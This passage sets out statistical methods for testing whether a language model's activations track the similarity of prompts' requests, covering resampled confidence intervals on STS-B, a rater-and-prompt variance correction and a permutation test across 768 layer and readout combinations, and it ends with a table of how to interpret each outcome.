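An approximate 95% confidence interval for a Spearman correlation ρ on n pairs starts from

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)) ± 1.96 √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)).

For a score of 0.70 on the 1,379 test pairs of STS-B, z runs from 0.81 to 0.93, which converts back to a correlation interval of 0.67 to 0.73. The same score on the 320 pairs in one group of families would give an interval of 0.63 to 0.76.

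The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but each original occurs in four of its family's eight pairs, so an unusual original affects half of them. The team should resample whole families instead. It would draw 200 families at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and do this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. For STS-B, the team would resample groups of connected sentences.

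If the pairs come from a complete table, as in representational similarity analysis, the team resamples prompts. A prompt drawn twice forms a pair with itself. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) leaves such pairs out.

Resampling prompts shows how much the score would vary with new prompts but the same raters. To allow for new raters as well, the team could resample both, but Schütt and colleagues show that this counts the measurement noise three times. They correct the variance with

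variance = 2 × (variance from raters + variance from prompts) − variance from both.

Suppose the true contributions are 1 from raters, 4 from prompts and 2 from noise, so the correct total is 7. Resampling raters gives 1 + 2 = 3, resampling prompts gives 4 + 2 = 6, and resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. The corrected value is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7.

To compare two measures, the team calculates the difference between their scores in each resample. The scores can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap, because the same difficult prompts tend to lower both.

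The 48 layers, four readouts and four raw measures give 768 combinations. If all of them were useless and independent, the best would still reach a correlation of about 0.18 on 320 pairs by chance. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real figure would be lower. Choosing the combination on validation pairs removes the bias of picking the best of many from the test score.

If the team also wants to say which layers reflect the request, it needs a separate correction:

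1. Toss a coin for each family. On heads, swap the ratings of its same-request and different-request pairs at each level of overlap.
2. Recalculate the correlation for all 768 combinations and record the highest.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.

A combination passes if its real correlation is higher than 95% of the recorded maximums. The swaps break the link between ratings and requests but keep the link between ratings and word overlap, so a measure cannot pass just by counting shared words.

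### What each outcome would show

The team should define a high score before looking at the results. One reasonable definition is that a measure beats word overlap and averaged word vectors on new prompts and gets at least 75% of the key comparisons right. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error at 75% is four to six percentage points, depending on how closely the two results within a family agree. If a measure scores high on STS-B but low on the new prompts, it probably captures topic and vocabulary more than the request. The team should then use the score on the new prompts to choose which row of the table applies.

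| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A raw measure scores high | Prompts with similar requests already have activations close together, at the chosen layer and readout. |
| Raw measures score low, but a linear map scores high | Similar requests are close along some directions, while other differences dominate the raw measures. The claim is stronger if the map needs few dimensions and few ratings, and if it fails on arbitrary similarities and on an untrained network. |
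| Only a flexible network scores high | The activations contain the information, but the network may have created the similarity itself. This is little evidence about how the model arranges its prompts. |
| All measures score low | The result is inconclusive until the team has tested other readouts, more ratings and an easy target such as word overlap. If the measures learn the easy target and more ratings don't help, similarity of request is probably hard to extract from these activations. |
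| A measure scores high on ratings, but its scores are unrelated to the gaps between replies | The measure predicts human judgment but not whether the model responds alike. It could help people find similar prompts, but it should not be used to predict the model's behaviour. |
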